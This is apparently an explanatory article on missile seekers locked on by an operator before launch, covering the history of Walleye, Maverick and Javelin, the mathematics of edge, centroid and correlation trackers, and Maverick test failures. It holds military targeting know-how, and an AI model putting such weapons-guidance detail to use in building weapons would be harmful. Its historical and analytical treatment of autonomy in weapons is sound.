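# Missile seekers locked on by a person before launch: from Walleye and Maverick to Javelin, and the arrival of learned recognition

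## What the operator does and what the missile does

Some guided missiles and bombs carry a camera in the nose. Before launch, a person uses the camera's picture to lock the weapon onto one object, and the weapon then steers itself to that object. American forces have used such weapons since 1967. The best-known are Walleye, a glide bomb with a television camera; Maverick, a rocket-powered missile carried by aircraft; and Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile.

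These weapons come up often in arguments about autonomy because a person looks at the picture and chooses the target, but no person has any part in the last seconds of the attack, or sometimes in a much longer stretch of it. Following a single shot helps show where the operator's role ends and the missile's begins.

### One engagement, from search to impact

Take a Javelin gunner in a defensive position, with several vehicles moving about two kilometres away.

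**Search.** The gunner sweeps an assigned sector through the command launch unit, a reusable box of sights and controls that clips onto the missile's launch tube. Its main sight is an imaging infrared sensor, which forms a picture from heat radiation, so a running engine shows up bright against cool ground. The gunner starts with a wide field of view (the angle a sensor shows at one time) of about six degrees, which covers some 210 metres of ground at that distance. The classical launch unit has no software to point out likely vehicles, so the gunner does all of the searching.

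Detection, recognition and identification have fixed meanings, and much of the later argument depends on the differences between them. Detection means seeing that something is there, such as a warm spot, a dust trail or a plume of exhaust. Recognition means telling its class, such as a tank rather than an armoured personnel carrier. The US Army teaches its gunners to decide first whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks, and then to look for a long gun and an engine at the rear. Identification means telling the exact type or the side it belongs to, and it is the hardest of the three. An ally may own the same model of tank as the enemy, and a thermal image shows little of the paint or markings. The gunner switches to a narrower, more magnified view for this work, but a person still makes the judgement.

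**Selection** means deciding which object to attack, which is separate from knowing what the objects are. It usually involves more than one person, and the missile plays no part in it. A leader gives each gunner a sector, sets which kinds of vehicle to attack first, and may call out one vehicle by its type and its distance from a landmark. The gunner applies these instructions to what is in the sight.

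**Lock.** The gunner switches on the seeker, the sensor and electronics in the missile's nose that measure the direction to the target. The seeker takes about ten seconds to cool down, and then its picture appears in the gunner's eyepiece. Its field of view is only one degree square, about 35 metres across at two kilometres, and its picture has less detail than the sight's. The designers could accept this because the gunner should already know what the object is. The gunner chooses either a steep flight path that comes down on the vehicle's roof or a flatter one that strikes its side, then frames the tank in a rectangle called the track gate and commands the lock. At lock-on, an algorithm called the tracker takes over and finds the marked object, or the same patch of scene, in each new image.

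Symbols in the eyepiece change to confirm the lock, but they show only that the tracker has something it can follow. The gunner must already have determined whether it is a tank and whose tank it is.

**Fire.** Once the lock is confirmed, the gunner pulls the trigger to launch the missile. This is the last decision a person makes. The gunner is under some time pressure, because the battery and coolant that serve the seeker before launch last about four minutes once it is running. The connector between the launch unit and the missile separates at launch, and no wire or radio link replaces it.

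**Track.** From here on the missile does everything. The tracker finds the tank in the newest image and measures how far it is from the centre. The electronics turn the camera to re-centre the tank, use the camera's angle to work out where the missile should head, and move the fins. This cycle repeats with each new image. At two kilometres the flight takes about 14 seconds. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers nearly 120 metres in that time, more than three times the width of the scene the seeker showed at lock-on. A missile that flew to the marked spot would hit empty ground, so the missile has to follow the tank.

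The camera can stay on the tank because it sits on a gimbal, a pivoted mount that lets it turn independently of the missile's body. On the steep path, the missile climbs to about 160 metres before descending, and during the climb the camera has to point well below where the nose is pointing. Onboard software calculates the exact path from the range, but it does not choose which vehicle to hit.

**Impact.** A switch in the nose closes when it strikes the target and sets off the warhead. No person confirms anything at this stage.

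### Before launch, after launch, and forgetting

Javelin locks on before launch, so its seeker is already tracking the operator's chosen target when the missile leaves the tube. Walleye worked the same way from an aircraft. According to the National Museum of the USAF's *Martin Marietta AGM-62 Walleye I*, the pilot locked on to the target on a television screen and then released the bomb, whose guidance system compared the locked image with the current one and corrected the course.

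The museum adds that people called Walleye a "fire and forget" weapon because the pilot did not have to control it on the way down. A fire-and-forget weapon needs nothing from the operator after launch. Weapons with this label often lock on before launch, and the two terms are easy to confuse, but "lock-on before launch" refers only to when the seeker gets its target, not to what the operator still has to do afterwards.

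With a later Walleye, a pilot could lock the bomb onto a target before release, and it could still be redirected in flight. According to *AGM-62 Walleye II*, a reference page of the Federation of American Scientists, the extended-range version carried a data link that sent back the bomb's picture until impact. The crew of the launching aircraft, or of a second one, could use the link to shift the aim point or pick a different target.

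With lock-on after launch, the missile's seeker acquires a target in flight. Raytheon proposed a Maverick with this option in the 1990s, under the name Longhorn. The directory entry *Raytheon (Hughes) AGM-65 Maverick* lists a data link for the purpose and a small jet engine for longer range, and records that the company never developed the missile. A data link lets a person study the picture from a missile already in flight and mark the target then, while a missile without one needs something on board to find the target. "Lock-on after launch" covers both cases, so a reader cannot know from the phrase alone whether a person chose the object the missile hit.

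Break-lock is the loss of the tracked object. If cloud comes between the camera and a tank, for example, the tracker has nothing left to match. One infrared Maverick, the AGM-65G, had a new autopilot that let the operator select a lower flight path to keep the missile out of cloud. This kind of break-lock is benign because the image visibly goes blank. The term also covers cases where the tracker shifts from the marked object to something beside it. It can then keep tracking as steadily as before, with no internal sign of the error.

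### Steered by hand, and searching alone

Two neighbouring arrangements make the middle one clearer.

Both Maverick and Javelin replaced weapons that kept the operator busy for the whole flight. Maverick grew out of disappointment in South-East Asia with the AGM-12 Bullpup, which the pilot steered by radio with a small stick all the way to the target. Javelin replaced the Dragon, whose gunner had to hold the cross hairs on the tank until the missile arrived while the launcher sent corrections down a wire. With either of the older weapons, the operator watched the target until impact and could at least try to send the missile somewhere else if the vehicle turned out to be an ambulance. But the operator had to stay in view of the enemy, and a flinch could spoil the shot.

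Weapons at the other end search for their own targets. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies over an area until its sensor detects a signal from an enemy radar, then dives on the radar. Its operators choose the area and the type of emitter in advance, but they can launch it without knowing that a particular radar exists.

Like Harpy, a missile locked before launch flies the last stretch automatically. The start of its engagement is closer to Bullpup's, because an operator has one particular object in view and fires at it. People can therefore reasonably describe the same weapon as "autonomous" or as "under human control", depending on which part of the engagement they are looking at.

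### Three weapons, thirty years

The US Navy's laboratory at China Lake in California developed Walleye. FAS dates the first demonstration of its automatic homing to January 1963, when a test bomb released from an attack jet hit its target directly. Production went to Martin Marietta in 1966, and the weapon entered service in 1967. According to HistoryNet, it was first used in combat on 19 May 1967, when a Navy pilot scored a direct hit on Hanoi's main power plant. The original Walleye homed by itself, though people sometimes think crews steered it by hand through a television picture, because later versions had a data link.

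Maverick followed in August 1972, when the US Air Force received the first production missiles, which also used television. A version with an imaging infrared seeker, which could work at night, arrived in the 1980s. By the time new production ended around 1999, the manufacturers had built more than 75,000 Mavericks of all types. Javelin's development contract came in 1989 and its first test flight in 1991, and the missile reached US Army units in 1996. It divides the work between operator and missile in the same way, but its operator is a single foot soldier.

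The sensor, electronics, launch platform and price changed over those thirty years, but the order of events stayed the same. In each of the three weapons, a person finds and marks the object, the tracker locks onto it, and the weapon launches only after that.

### Who has chosen the target?

When the tracker follows what a person marked, who has chosen the target?

The person, rather than the missile, is most naturally said to choose the target, because a classical tracker contains no description of a tank or any other kind of object. At most, it has a record of how one part of one picture looked. If the marked tank drives behind a barn and stays there, the missile does not search for another tank. It may hit some other object, but only through an accidental match. If the gunner mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, the missile will follow it just as well, and that terrible error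 is still the gunner's choice.

The operator marks part of an image, however, and that part may not show the object they intended to hit. FAS reports that during the 1991 Gulf War, F/A-18 pilots using Walleye sometimes could not tell a target from its shadow, which made it hard to be sure which one they had designated. A pilot who meant to hit a building but locked onto its shadow would send the bomb toward the shadow.

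Flight time is also a difficulty. Fourteen seconds is short, but the National Museum of the USAF gives the first Walleye a range of 16 miles, and a glide of anything near that distance is long enough for a bus to pull up at the target. With a true fire-and-forget weapon, nobody can reverse the decision after launch. Reasonable people disagree about whether a decision still counts as human control when it can no longer respond to events, and the answer probably depends on how long the flight is and how crowded the place is.

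The idea that the gunner chooses the target and the missile only follows it also depends heavily on how little the tracker contains. If engineers add software trained on labelled pictures to tell tanks from trucks, the missile may look the same and the gunner may go through the same motions, but the weapon now carries a description of a kind of object. How much of the choice remains with the gunner depends on what the software is allowed to do with that description. It might suggest a vehicle before the lock, help the tracker follow the marked one, or find a replacement when the marked one is gone.

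## Walleye: a television camera that holds a point of contrast

Walleye's tracker followed a point in a television picture where light met dark, and had no other way to distinguish a power station from a car park. This explains much of the bomb's success and failure in Vietnam. Walleye is also an early case of engineers removing the operator's role during a weapon's flight, then restoring it within a few years.

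### From Korean bridges to a homing bomb

Credit for the automatic television tracker seems to belong to Jack Crawford, William Woodworth and G. Lewis. The Navy's own history, Lawson's *History of the Navy at China Lake, California, Volume 4*, names Crawford and Woodworth as the co-inventors and says they asked their department head to support the tracker in 1957. *China Lake Patents* (Clarke, 2017) lists a "television tracking system" under all three names. The patent was issued in April 1973 after a delay of 11 years, so the application probably dates from about 1962. Popular accounts often begin with Norman Kay, a China Lake engineer who may well have built an early television camera at home in 1958.

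Crawford traced the project partly to bomb-damage photographs from the Korean War, which showed a bridge still standing in cratered countryside after pilots had repeatedly risked their lives attacking it.

American engineers had already tried television guidance in the 1940s. They put a camera in the nose of a glider missile called Robin and a transmitter in its tail, and an operator watched the picture and steered by radio. The operator's aircraft had to stay nearby until impact, and an enemy could jam the picture or the steering signals. A bomb that tracked the target by itself would avoid both problems. Fred Alpers and a team at the Navy's laboratory in Corona, California, developed an automatic edge tracker in 1951, but they could not persuade anyone to adopt it, and no missile ever flew with it.

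Crawford and Woodworth took up the work six years later. China Lake's technical director, William McLean, thought it would fail but let them try. Their group funded it from the station's overhead and with informal help from other programmes, including the Sidewinder air-to-air missile. They also borrowed Sidewinder's gyroscopic stabilisation to keep the camera steady.

The first self-guided air launch, in 1962, failed because someone had connected a control loop backwards. The loop increased each error instead of reducing it, and the bomb fell out of control. The second bomb, launched on 27 November 1962, guided itself to its target. HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995* dates the first demonstration of automatic homing to 29 January 1963, and FAS gives the same month. The November drop was probably a development test and the January one a formal showing. *Martin Marietta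 AGM-62 Walleye* (Parsch, 2002) dates the start of development to 1963. China Lake did submit its development plan in April 1963, but the bomb had already flown and hit its target by then.

Pilot production began in 1965, and Martin Marietta's production contract was worth $24 million. On 12 January 1967 the Navy declared Walleye ready and sent it to Vietnam with attack squadron VA-212, aboard the carrier *Bon Homme Richard*.

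### Following an edge

Walleye's camera produced an ordinary American television signal, a voltage that varied with the brightness of the scene. The camera scanned the scene in horizontal lines, 525 to a picture and 30 pictures a second, so each line took about 63 millionths of a second. When the scan passed from a pale roof to dark trees, the voltage changed sharply. The time since the line began gave the distance of the roof's edge across the picture, and the count of lines gave its distance down.

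The tracker worked inside a track gate, which is defined by timing in a television signal. The electronics use only a short stretch of certain lines and ignore the rest. An edge tracker then checks where in the gate the jump in brightness falls. If the roof's edge was in the middle of the gate and now appears to the right, the scene has shifted, and the circuit moves the gate right to follow it. The tracker can locate a long straight edge well across its length but poorly along it, so it holds a corner better than the middle of a wall.

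Lawson treats Crawford's two-loop design as the breakthrough. In the first loop, the electronics moved the gate across the picture to follow the edge, with no moving parts. In the second, the gimbal turned the camera to follow the gate, which brought the edge back towards the centre of the view. The split makes sense because the gate can move almost at once when the bomb jolts, while the camera takes time to turn.

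According to Woodworth, the two loops together were stable and gave error signals that the designers could easily use to control the fins. If the camera has to keep turning right to stay on the roof, the bomb is heading too far left, and the fins steer it to the right. The target grows in the picture as the bomb approaches, but the camera can still follow its edge. An automatic light-level control kept the picture usable as the brightness of the scene changed.

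Marc Moulton, who worked on the second-generation seeker, said of the tracker, "It's not smart enough to know that a bridge is a bridge." The tracker could find an edge and try to stay on it.

A screen in the cockpit showed the picture from the bomb's camera, with crosshairs marking the spot the tracker was using. The pilot placed the crosshairs on a part of the target that stood out, commanded the lock, checked that they stayed there, and released the bomb. The pilot could then turn away. The designers put the picture in the cockpit so that the pilot could see what the weapon had locked onto, and for a fixed target in clear air this was a fairly good check. But it applied only to the moment of release, and the designers were planning for flights of perhaps a minute and a half. The pilot could not tell from the crosshairs whether the edge of a roof, for example, would still stand out after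 a cloud's shadow had crossed it.

The Walleye bomb that went to Vietnam in 1967 homed by itself after the lock, so reference works that class Walleye with hand-steered weapons are wrong about it. The National Museum of the USAF and FAS both describe it as self-homing, and President Lyndon Johnson said the same at a press conference in early 1964.

The way VA-212 flew is even better evidence that the bomb did not send back a picture. To find out where their Walleyes hit, the squadron's pilots flew in pairs, and the second aircraft followed the bomb towards the target with cameras, through enemy fire. They knew the danger from a test in June 1965, when a Walleye threw a trailer's wheel and axle into the air, ripping a wing off the camera aircraft and killing the pilot, Douglas Mayfield. Mike Cater, one of the VA-212 pilots, later called the practice stupid but said that watching the bomb hit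 was the only way to get the data.

### What it hit and what it destroyed

Walleye was probably first used in combat about two months before the Hanoi power plant strike, which HistoryNet counts as the first use. Lawson prints a photograph, dated 11 March, of two Walleyes under an aircraft on the carrier's deck, ready for their first flight over Vietnam. The power plant strike settled the argument about whether the bomb worked.

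Walleye was very accurate in its early launches. In 50 test launches during 1966, the bomb hit with no measurable miss 31 times. On its 1967 tour, VA-212 launched a few more than 43 Walleyes and counted 39 on-target hits, or about nine in ten. In the Air Force's own combat evaluation, F-4 fighters scored eight direct hits in nine launches.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The Navy had selected six pilots for the job. The Air Force trials, which FAS dates from August 1967, went well in good visibility, against lightly defended targets that contrasted strongly with their surroundings. Later operations in harder conditions were less successful.

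Walleye's success rate was lower over a longer period. Lawson (2022), in *Holding the Course*, the next volume of the Navy's history, gives a rate of 71 per cent for the 629 first-model Walleyes that crews dropped between 1966 and the end of 1973, which means roughly 180 failed. The count starts before the bomb reached Vietnam, so it may include some test drops. It also uses a stricter measure than the 1967 scores. To succeed, a bomb had to guide to within 15 feet of the target, its fuze and warhead had to work, and it had to damage the target. A bomb that hit the right window but failed to explode counts as a failure here and might have counted as a hit in 1967. It is hard to say how much of the decline comes from the definition and how much from worse weather and less suitable targets.

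Contrast was the main limit on the tracker. A grey building on grey ground produced only a small jump in the voltage, and the tracker could lose it or slide to a stronger edge nearby. Haze reduced the contrast further by scattering light into the camera. Engineers at China Lake later fitted camera tubes that worked in deep red light, because most of the scattered light is towards the blue end of the spectrum. These tubes helped in haze and smoke, but not when a target looked like its background or when a building's shadow had a sharper edge than the building itself. Shadows still gave American pilots trouble in 1991, even with later versions of the bomb.

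The damage a Walleye did depended on its warhead as much as on its tracker. The first version carried an 850-pound warhead with about 470 pounds of explosive. In a test in April 1966, a live Walleye destroyed a target of reinforced concrete 18 inches thick, and the bomb did well against buildings. It was less effective against large bridges, even though Crawford had started from photographs of a bridge that bombs kept missing. In the best-known case, Navy pilots hit the Thanh Hoa bridge, a heavy road and rail crossing in North Vietnam, with Walleyes in March 1967, but the bridge stayed up.

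The fleet asked for a bigger weapon, and Walleye II, which crews called Fat Albert, reached the Navy in June 1972 with a 2,000-pound warhead and more than twice the explosive. By that December crews had launched 85 in combat, and Lawson gives a success rate of 81 per cent. The guidance had also improved, so the heavier warhead was not the only reason for the ten-point increase.

Distance from the aim point matters more than damage when judging the lock as a form of control over targets. A bomb that hits the chosen bridge span but leaves it standing has still gone where the pilot sent it. The published rates don't separate accuracy from damage, so a failure might be a dud that hit the right roof or a working bomb that hit the wrong street, and only the latter is a failure of the lock.

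Use also stayed low. Manufacturers had built 9,858 of the first model by 1970, about fifteen times as many as crews dropped by the end of 1973. The halt in bombing North Vietnam from November 1968 explains part of that gap. The need for clear air and a strong edge probably explains some of the rest, since the Air Force in particular rarely used the bomb.

### A picture that came back

Engineers at China Lake had set out to build a bomb that pilots could release and leave, but longer range made this harder. In March 1970 they began work on the Walleye II, a version with a longer glide. It eventually reached about 45 miles, compared with 16 for the original.

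Max Smith, who managed the programme, explained that a camera at 30 nautical miles can pick out a town, a bend in a river or a mountain top, but not a window or a door. Suppose the picture covers three degrees from top to bottom and has about 480 visible lines. At that distance each line covers about six metres of the scene, so a door is too small to fill even one line, and no tracker can lock onto it.

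The engineers addressed this problem with the data link. The crew locked the bomb onto something large near the target and released it, and it flew on that lock for 10, 15 or 20 nautical miles. Once the target was clear enough in the picture, a crew member moved the aim point with a small joystick and could then lock the tracker again or steer by hand until impact.

With the 1967 bomb, the pilot chose the target by locking on before launch, but with the long-range version this first lock might only set a direction, and a person chose the target later from a better picture. A rule that required only a lock before launch would therefore treat a lock on a river bend the same as a lock on a power station.

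A 1972 test shows how far the first lock could be from the final target. The pilot was supposed to lock onto a group of ten trailers, launch, turn away and then shift the aim point to a truck 8,000 yards down the road. Before launch, the tracker locked onto a patch of ground to the left of the trailers, but ground control told the pilot to launch anyway. He took command 38 seconds into the flight and moved the lock to the trailers. He corrected it again about 12 seconds later, and at 82 seconds he began to search for the truck, but clouds blocked the view. At 100 seconds ground control told him to steer for the upper right-hand trailer. The bomb hit the centre of that trailer 132 seconds after launch, when his aircraft was about 46 kilometres away.

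The Navy reasonably counted this as a success. With the original Walleye, a pilot who released on that lock would have bombed empty ground. But the pilot had seen the error before launch, so a crew with the older bomb could have held fire and tried the lock again. The link was more valuable for errors and changes that nobody could see at release. It also let a crew send a second bomb to the same point.

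The operator could still fail to find the target in time. The Navy tried three of the new bombs in combat in July 1972. One demolished a vehicle bridge, and an operator steered another into the mouth of a cave to destroy a coastal gun. Bad weather forced a steeper launch than planned for the third. Its controller, in a trailing aircraft, did not recognise the target area, and the bomb hit the ground before he could find the target.

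The data link also brought back a weakness of the 1940s designs, because an enemy could try to jam it. Engineers later produced a more resistant version. The Navy evidently thought the link was worth the risk, since by 1979 it was converting all its Walleyes, including the smaller first model, to use it. The tracker stayed in the bomb and could still guide it through the last stretch alone, but an operator could now see which edge the tracker was following and switch it to another.

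## How centroid, edge and correlation trackers work

Walleye's tracker followed an edge. Two other common ways to find the same object in each new picture are centroid and correlation tracking. A centroid tracker follows the middle of the pixels that stand out from the background, and a correlation tracker searches the new picture for the part that best matches a stored patch. *A Television System with Automatic Target Tracking Capability* (1967) describes equipment that could follow either a centroid or a leading edge, so designers already had a choice in the year Walleye entered service. Some designers later combined methods, as in the patent *Dual mode video tracker*, which covers a device with both a centroid and a correlation processor.

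Whichever method it uses, a tracker gives the object's distance from the centre of the picture as two numbers, one across and one down. Chauhan, Singh and colleagues (2008) describe a typical tracker in *Auto-video Tracking System*, based on their work at an Indian defence laboratory. It sends each number as eight bits, allowing 256 values, and sends a new pair 50 times a second. The steering uses these two numbers, which contain no information about what the object is.

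### The middle of the hot pixels

A centroid tracker first has to separate the object from its background. In an infrared picture of a tank on cool ground, a threshold can do this: pixels brighter than the threshold count as target and the others don't. A fixed threshold would fail as the scene changed, so the tracker calculates a new one from the picture. Chauhan and colleagues give this rule:

$$V_{th} = V_{ave} + N\,(V_{peak} - V_{ave})$$

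Here $V_{ave}$ is the average brightness inside the gate, $V_{peak}$ is the peak brightness, and $N$ is a setting between 0.1 and 0.9. If the average is 100, the peak is 150 and $N$ is 0.5, the threshold is 125.

The tracker then averages the positions of the $n$ pixels that passed:

$$x_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad y_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

Some designs also give brighter pixels more weight in the average.

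Suppose a tank shows up as 12 hot pixels centred at x = 10. Then six pixels of a nearby fire, centred at x = 16, enter the gate. The tracker now averages all 18:

$$x_c = \frac{12 \times 10 + 6 \times 16}{18} = \frac{216}{18} = 12$$

If the tank is three pixels wide and four high, x = 12 is just off its side. The missile is now steering for a spot between the tank and the fire, where there may be nothing.

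A much hotter fire causes a different error. If it raises the peak from 150 to 250 and the average from 100 to 110, the threshold rises to 180, and the tank's pixels, at 150 or below, no longer count. Only the fire's six pixels remain, so the centroid moves to x = 16. The tracker now follows the fire instead of the tank, although its software contains no rule for switching targets.

The track gate is the main protection against both errors, because pixels outside it don't enter the sum. A tight gate keeps the fire out, but one that is too tight also cuts off part of the tank.

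Chauhan and colleagues recommend centroid trackers for fast objects against a plain background, such as aircraft in the sky. The method needs fairly little computation and keeps the aim point at the centre of the object. For land vehicles, they prefer correlation and rate the centroid method as only a possible choice. Many Mavericks nevertheless used a centroid tracker against tanks.

### The place where brightness jumps

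Walleye's circuits picked out an edge as a jump in voltage. In a picture made of pixels, the same rule marks the places on each line where

$$|I(x+1) - I(x)| > T$$

with $I$ for brightness and $T$ for a threshold. The tracker can follow one such jump or, if it finds both a left and a right edge, the point halfway between them.

Early circuits could do this only roughly. According to the patent *Time Discriminator Circuit For Edge Tracking Target Contours*, they averaged their measurements in a way that limited them to straight stretches of edge, which made a lasting lock very difficult. Another patent, *Contour fitting pictorial tracking gate*, describes a gate that fits itself to the object's outline one line at a time, so that its centreline stays in the middle of the object. If the object moves more than half its own width in the sixtieth of a second between scans, the centreline no longer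 meets it and the tracker loses it.

Edge trackers can slide onto shadows, as Walleye's did, and they are more sensitive than centroid or correlation trackers to noise, the random flicker in a sensor's picture. They find edges by subtracting one pixel from another, which combines the noise in both. Chauhan and colleagues estimate that a centroid or correlation tracker can work once the signal is more than twice the noise, while an edge tracker needs a signal more than four times the noise.

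An edge tracker doesn't need the whole object in view. It can hold the corner of a warehouse even when the warehouse fills the picture, which would leave a centroid tracker no background to compare it with.

### The patch that matches best

At lock-on, a correlation tracker stores a small piece of the image, called a template. It then lays the template over each possible position in part of the next image, scores every position and takes the highest score. The usual score is the normalised correlation:

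$$\rho(u,v) = \frac{\sum \left(I(x+u,y+v)-\bar I\right)\left(T(x,y)-\bar T\right)}{\sqrt{\sum \left(I(x+u,y+v)-\bar I\right)^2 \; \sum \left(T(x,y)-\bar T\right)^2}}$$

In this formula, $T$ is the template, $I$ is the new image, $u$ and $v$ are the shift across and down, and the bars mark averages over the patch. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a three-pixel template has the values 10, 20, 30 and the new strip has 50, 70, 90. Subtracting each strip's average leaves −10, 0, 10 and −20, 0, 20. The top and bottom of the fraction are then both 400, so the score is 1, a perfect match, even though every pixel value has changed. A reversed strip of 90, 70, 50 scores −1. Because the score depends on the pattern of light and dark, it can stay high when a cloud dims the whole scene.

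A correlation tracker always finds some position with the highest score, even after the object has disappeared behind a hill. It therefore needs a minimum score, below which it treats the object as lost. Chauhan and colleagues suggest using the quality of the match as a measure of confidence.

The method also takes a lot of calculation. They put the limit for a correlation tracker at about four pixels of movement in each fiftieth of a second. If each pixel covers 20 centimetres at two kilometres, an aircraft crossing the view at that range at the speed of sound moves about 30 pixels in that time, too many for the tracker, while a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour moves less than one.

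Correlation works well on a scene with plenty of detail and no clear outline. But it aims at the middle of the patch, which may not be the middle of the object. In lecture slides on tracking, Robert Collins says a fixed template can fail when something in the background matches it or when the object's appearance changes. A missile's view of its target always changes, because the target grows in the picture and often turns.

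### Updating the patch, and drift

A tracker can cope with a target's changing appearance by replacing the template as the missile flies. After each match, it cuts a new patch from the place where it found the object and uses that patch on the next image. But each match is slightly off, so each new patch is slightly off-centre, and these errors build up into what engineers call drift.

A small error that is always in the same direction is much worse than random jitter of the same size. Suppose every update misplaces the patch by a tenth of a pixel. A 14-second flight at 30 images a second has 420 updates. If all the errors are in the same direction, the patch ends up 42 pixels from where it began. If the directions are random, the errors partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, typically reaching about two pixels.

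In *The Template Update Problem* (2003), Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker compared three ways of handling this on a 972-frame video of a car. They let the template shift, rotate and change size, and scored matches by squared differences in brightness instead of normalised correlation. The tracker lost the car after frame 312 when the template was never updated, and had drifted off it by about frame 200 when the template was replaced in every frame.

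The third method tracked the car to the end of the video. It first finds the car with the latest template, then starts from that position and realigns the result with the first template. If the two positions are too far apart, it skips the template update for that frame. The paper presents only one video in detail, described as typical, but it also reports many thousands of trials in which the tracker started from slightly wrong positions. In those trials, this method recovered far more often than the fixed template.

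Drift matters to who chose the target, because the operator marked only the first template. With simple updating, each new template records what the tracker matched a moment earlier. After enough updates, the template may show nothing that the operator marked, even though each match looked good. A tracker that keeps returning to the first template stays tied to the operator's choice.

A template of the wrong size can also make the tracker lose its target. In *Adaptive Edge-Enhanced Correlation Based Robust and Real-Time Visual Tracking Framework*, Ahmed (2008) used a fixed-size template to track a car driving away from the camera. As the car shrank in the image, road and scenery filled most of the template, and from frame 75 the tracker followed the background. In another video, Ahmed started with a template that was too large for the bird being tracked. The bird slid away from the middle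 of the template, and at frame 347 the tracker switched to another bird of the same kind. When the software trimmed the template to fit, the tracker held the original bird to frame 2,600.

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Infrared target tracking based on proximal robust principal component analysis method*, warn that frequent template updates build up error and infrequent ones leave the template out of date. Their tracker stops updating when something blocks the view, so that it doesn't store a picture of the obstacle.

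### The last second and a half

The growth of the target in the picture affects all three methods. An object of width $w$ at distance $R$ fills an angle of about $w/R$. If the missile closes at a steady speed $v$ and has $t$ seconds left, then $R = vt$, and

$$\theta \approx \frac{w}{v\,t}$$

The target's apparent size is therefore inversely proportional to the time left before impact. It doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it changes slowly for most of the flight and very quickly at the end.

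One Maverick test provides real times for this formula. Schafer Corporation's *USAF Weapon System Evaluation Program* (1999), a contractor's report on Air Force test launches, includes frames from a missile with the call sign Hammer 22, three of them taken 1.42, 0.5 and 0.17 seconds before it flew over the tank it was tracking. If we treat the flyover as the impact and assume a steady speed, the tank's image became about 2.8 times as wide (1.42/0.5) in the 0.92 seconds between the first two frames, and about 2.9 times as wide again (0.5/0.17) in the next 0.33 seconds. Over the whole 1.25 seconds, it became more than eight times as wide.

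The seeker produced 30 images a second. The tank grew by about 2 per cent from one image to the next at 1.42 seconds before impact, by 7 per cent at half a second, and by about 24 per cent at 0.17 seconds. At that last rate, a gate that fitted the tank in one image was about a fifth too narrow for the next. The software therefore has to enlarge the gate quickly, and the software in one model of Maverick did not enlarge it quickly enough.

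### Fourteen missiles that flew over

Every year, ordinary US Air Force squadrons test the Maverick by launching missiles from stock. Before launch, technicians fit each missile with a transmitter that sends back the seeker's picture, and surveyors later measure where the missile lands. These tests are therefore better evidence than a manufacturer's demonstration, though the targets are undefended and on a test range.

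The AGM-65G, an infrared Maverick with a heavier warhead than the earlier AGM-65D, often missed small targets in centroid mode. Between 1993 and February 1998, crews launched 90 AGM-65Gs in this mode at targets about the size of a tank. Fifty hit, 14 flew over the target and 26 missed in other ways, for a hit rate of 0.556. Over the same period, the AGM-65D had a hit rate of 0.708 in 65 launches.

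The pattern was especially clear at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in February 1998. Eleven television-guided Mavericks hit their tanks. Three AGM-65Gs hit simulated buildings, two of them in centroid mode. The other three AGM-65Gs, all locked in centroid mode onto tank-sized objects, flew over them. The fault probably went unnoticed against buildings because a missile that steers somewhat off the centre of a building still hits it.

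When a pilot locks an AGM-65G in centroid mode, the software examines every pixel and line, calculates a centroid and places the gate around the object. It then updates the centroid 30 times a second from a smaller sample. In each direction, the sample covers ten pixels or half the gate, whichever is less. For a tank it is usually half the gate, so a gate that is too small makes the sample too small as well.

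Staff at a guided-weapons laboratory at Eglin measured the gates and found that the AGM-65G's gate grew about a third as fast as the AGM-65D's for the same target. The specifications gave both models the same equations for this growth, so the AGM-65G was not behaving as specified.

As a rough calculation, suppose the gate fits the tank at 1.42 seconds and from then on gains only a third of the width it should. At 0.17 seconds the tank is about 8.4 times as wide as before and the gate only 3.5 times, so the gate covers about two-fifths of the tank's width. Nearly every pixel inside the gate is then hot, so the centroid of those pixels is the middle of the gate, wherever the gate is on the tank, and can't be used to bring the gate back to the tank's centre.

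In Hammer 22's frame from 0.17 seconds before the overflight, the gate had moved off the tank's true centre. The missile kept steering to the false centre and hit the ground at the spot inside the gate. Although the tracker had lost the tank, the missile's own checks registered a normal track all the way down, with no break-lock or other fault.

Schafer Corporation argued that the slow gates explained the AGM-65G's poor record. If all 14 overflights had been hits, the hit rate would have been 0.711, almost the same as the AGM-65D's, but it is generous to assume that all 14 would have hit. The gap between the two models is only 15 percentage points in fairly small samples, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The laboratory measurement and the frames are stronger evidence than the hit rates because they show the fault itself, but they don't explain the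 other 26 misses.

The manufacturer changed the tracking software, and the Air Force planned flight tests of the new version for February and May 1999. Schafer Corporation had also asked for more work on the exact cause, so the report gives better evidence for the diagnosis than for the fix. Chauhan and colleagues suggest using the target's growth from image to image to check whether a centroid tracker's track can be trusted. That check might have exposed the fault in flight, because the measured growth was far too slow.

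### Fires, debris and the wrong building

In one of the three cases at Eglin where the missile flew over, the pilot had locked it onto a fire on the ground instead of a tank.

The report's table of launches lists this missile as Hammer 21, released at an altitude of 700 feet and 6,358 feet from its target, a "fire". A later passage attributes the invalid target to Hammer 23. That is almost certainly an error, because the table lists a tank as Hammer 23's target, and the report's account of the individual launches also gives the fire as Hammer 21's target. The 90 launches at small targets therefore include one at a fire.

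According to Schafer Corporation, the fire had a stable signature similar to a tank's. It resembled a tank in the few properties that the tracker used, such as heat and compact shape. The missile tracked the fire steadily until the fire's image outgrew the gate, then flew over it, as the other two missiles had flown over their tanks.

At a range in Utah that August, two AGM-65Ds followed hot spots or fires near the tanks they were supposed to hit. An AGM-65G locked onto debris from a simulated building that an earlier missile had struck. Battlefields have plenty of burning wreckage, so these cases probably represent combat better than a clean range with one warm tank.

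In some of the August launches, the evaluators could also see the loss of lock in the picture. One AGM-65G had several objects inside its gate at launch. They had shifted by the next frame, and in the frame after that the gate had closed on an empty area above them. An AGM-65D jerked as it left the launcher, probably because the launcher released it too late. The tank jumped to the top right of the gate, then to the bottom, and was outside it within a tenth of a second. The software started a routine to recapture the tank, but the missile still broke lock.

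Correlation also had problems. The AGM-65G has a correlation mode, called area track, for large targets. In June 1998, crews in Utah launched five missiles in this mode at simulated buildings from an average of 28,575 feet. Evaluators scored all five as misses. Two hit the buildings they were locked onto, but the pilots had picked the wrong ones. Two flew over the target, and one fell short, apparently because it had locked onto the ground in front of the target.

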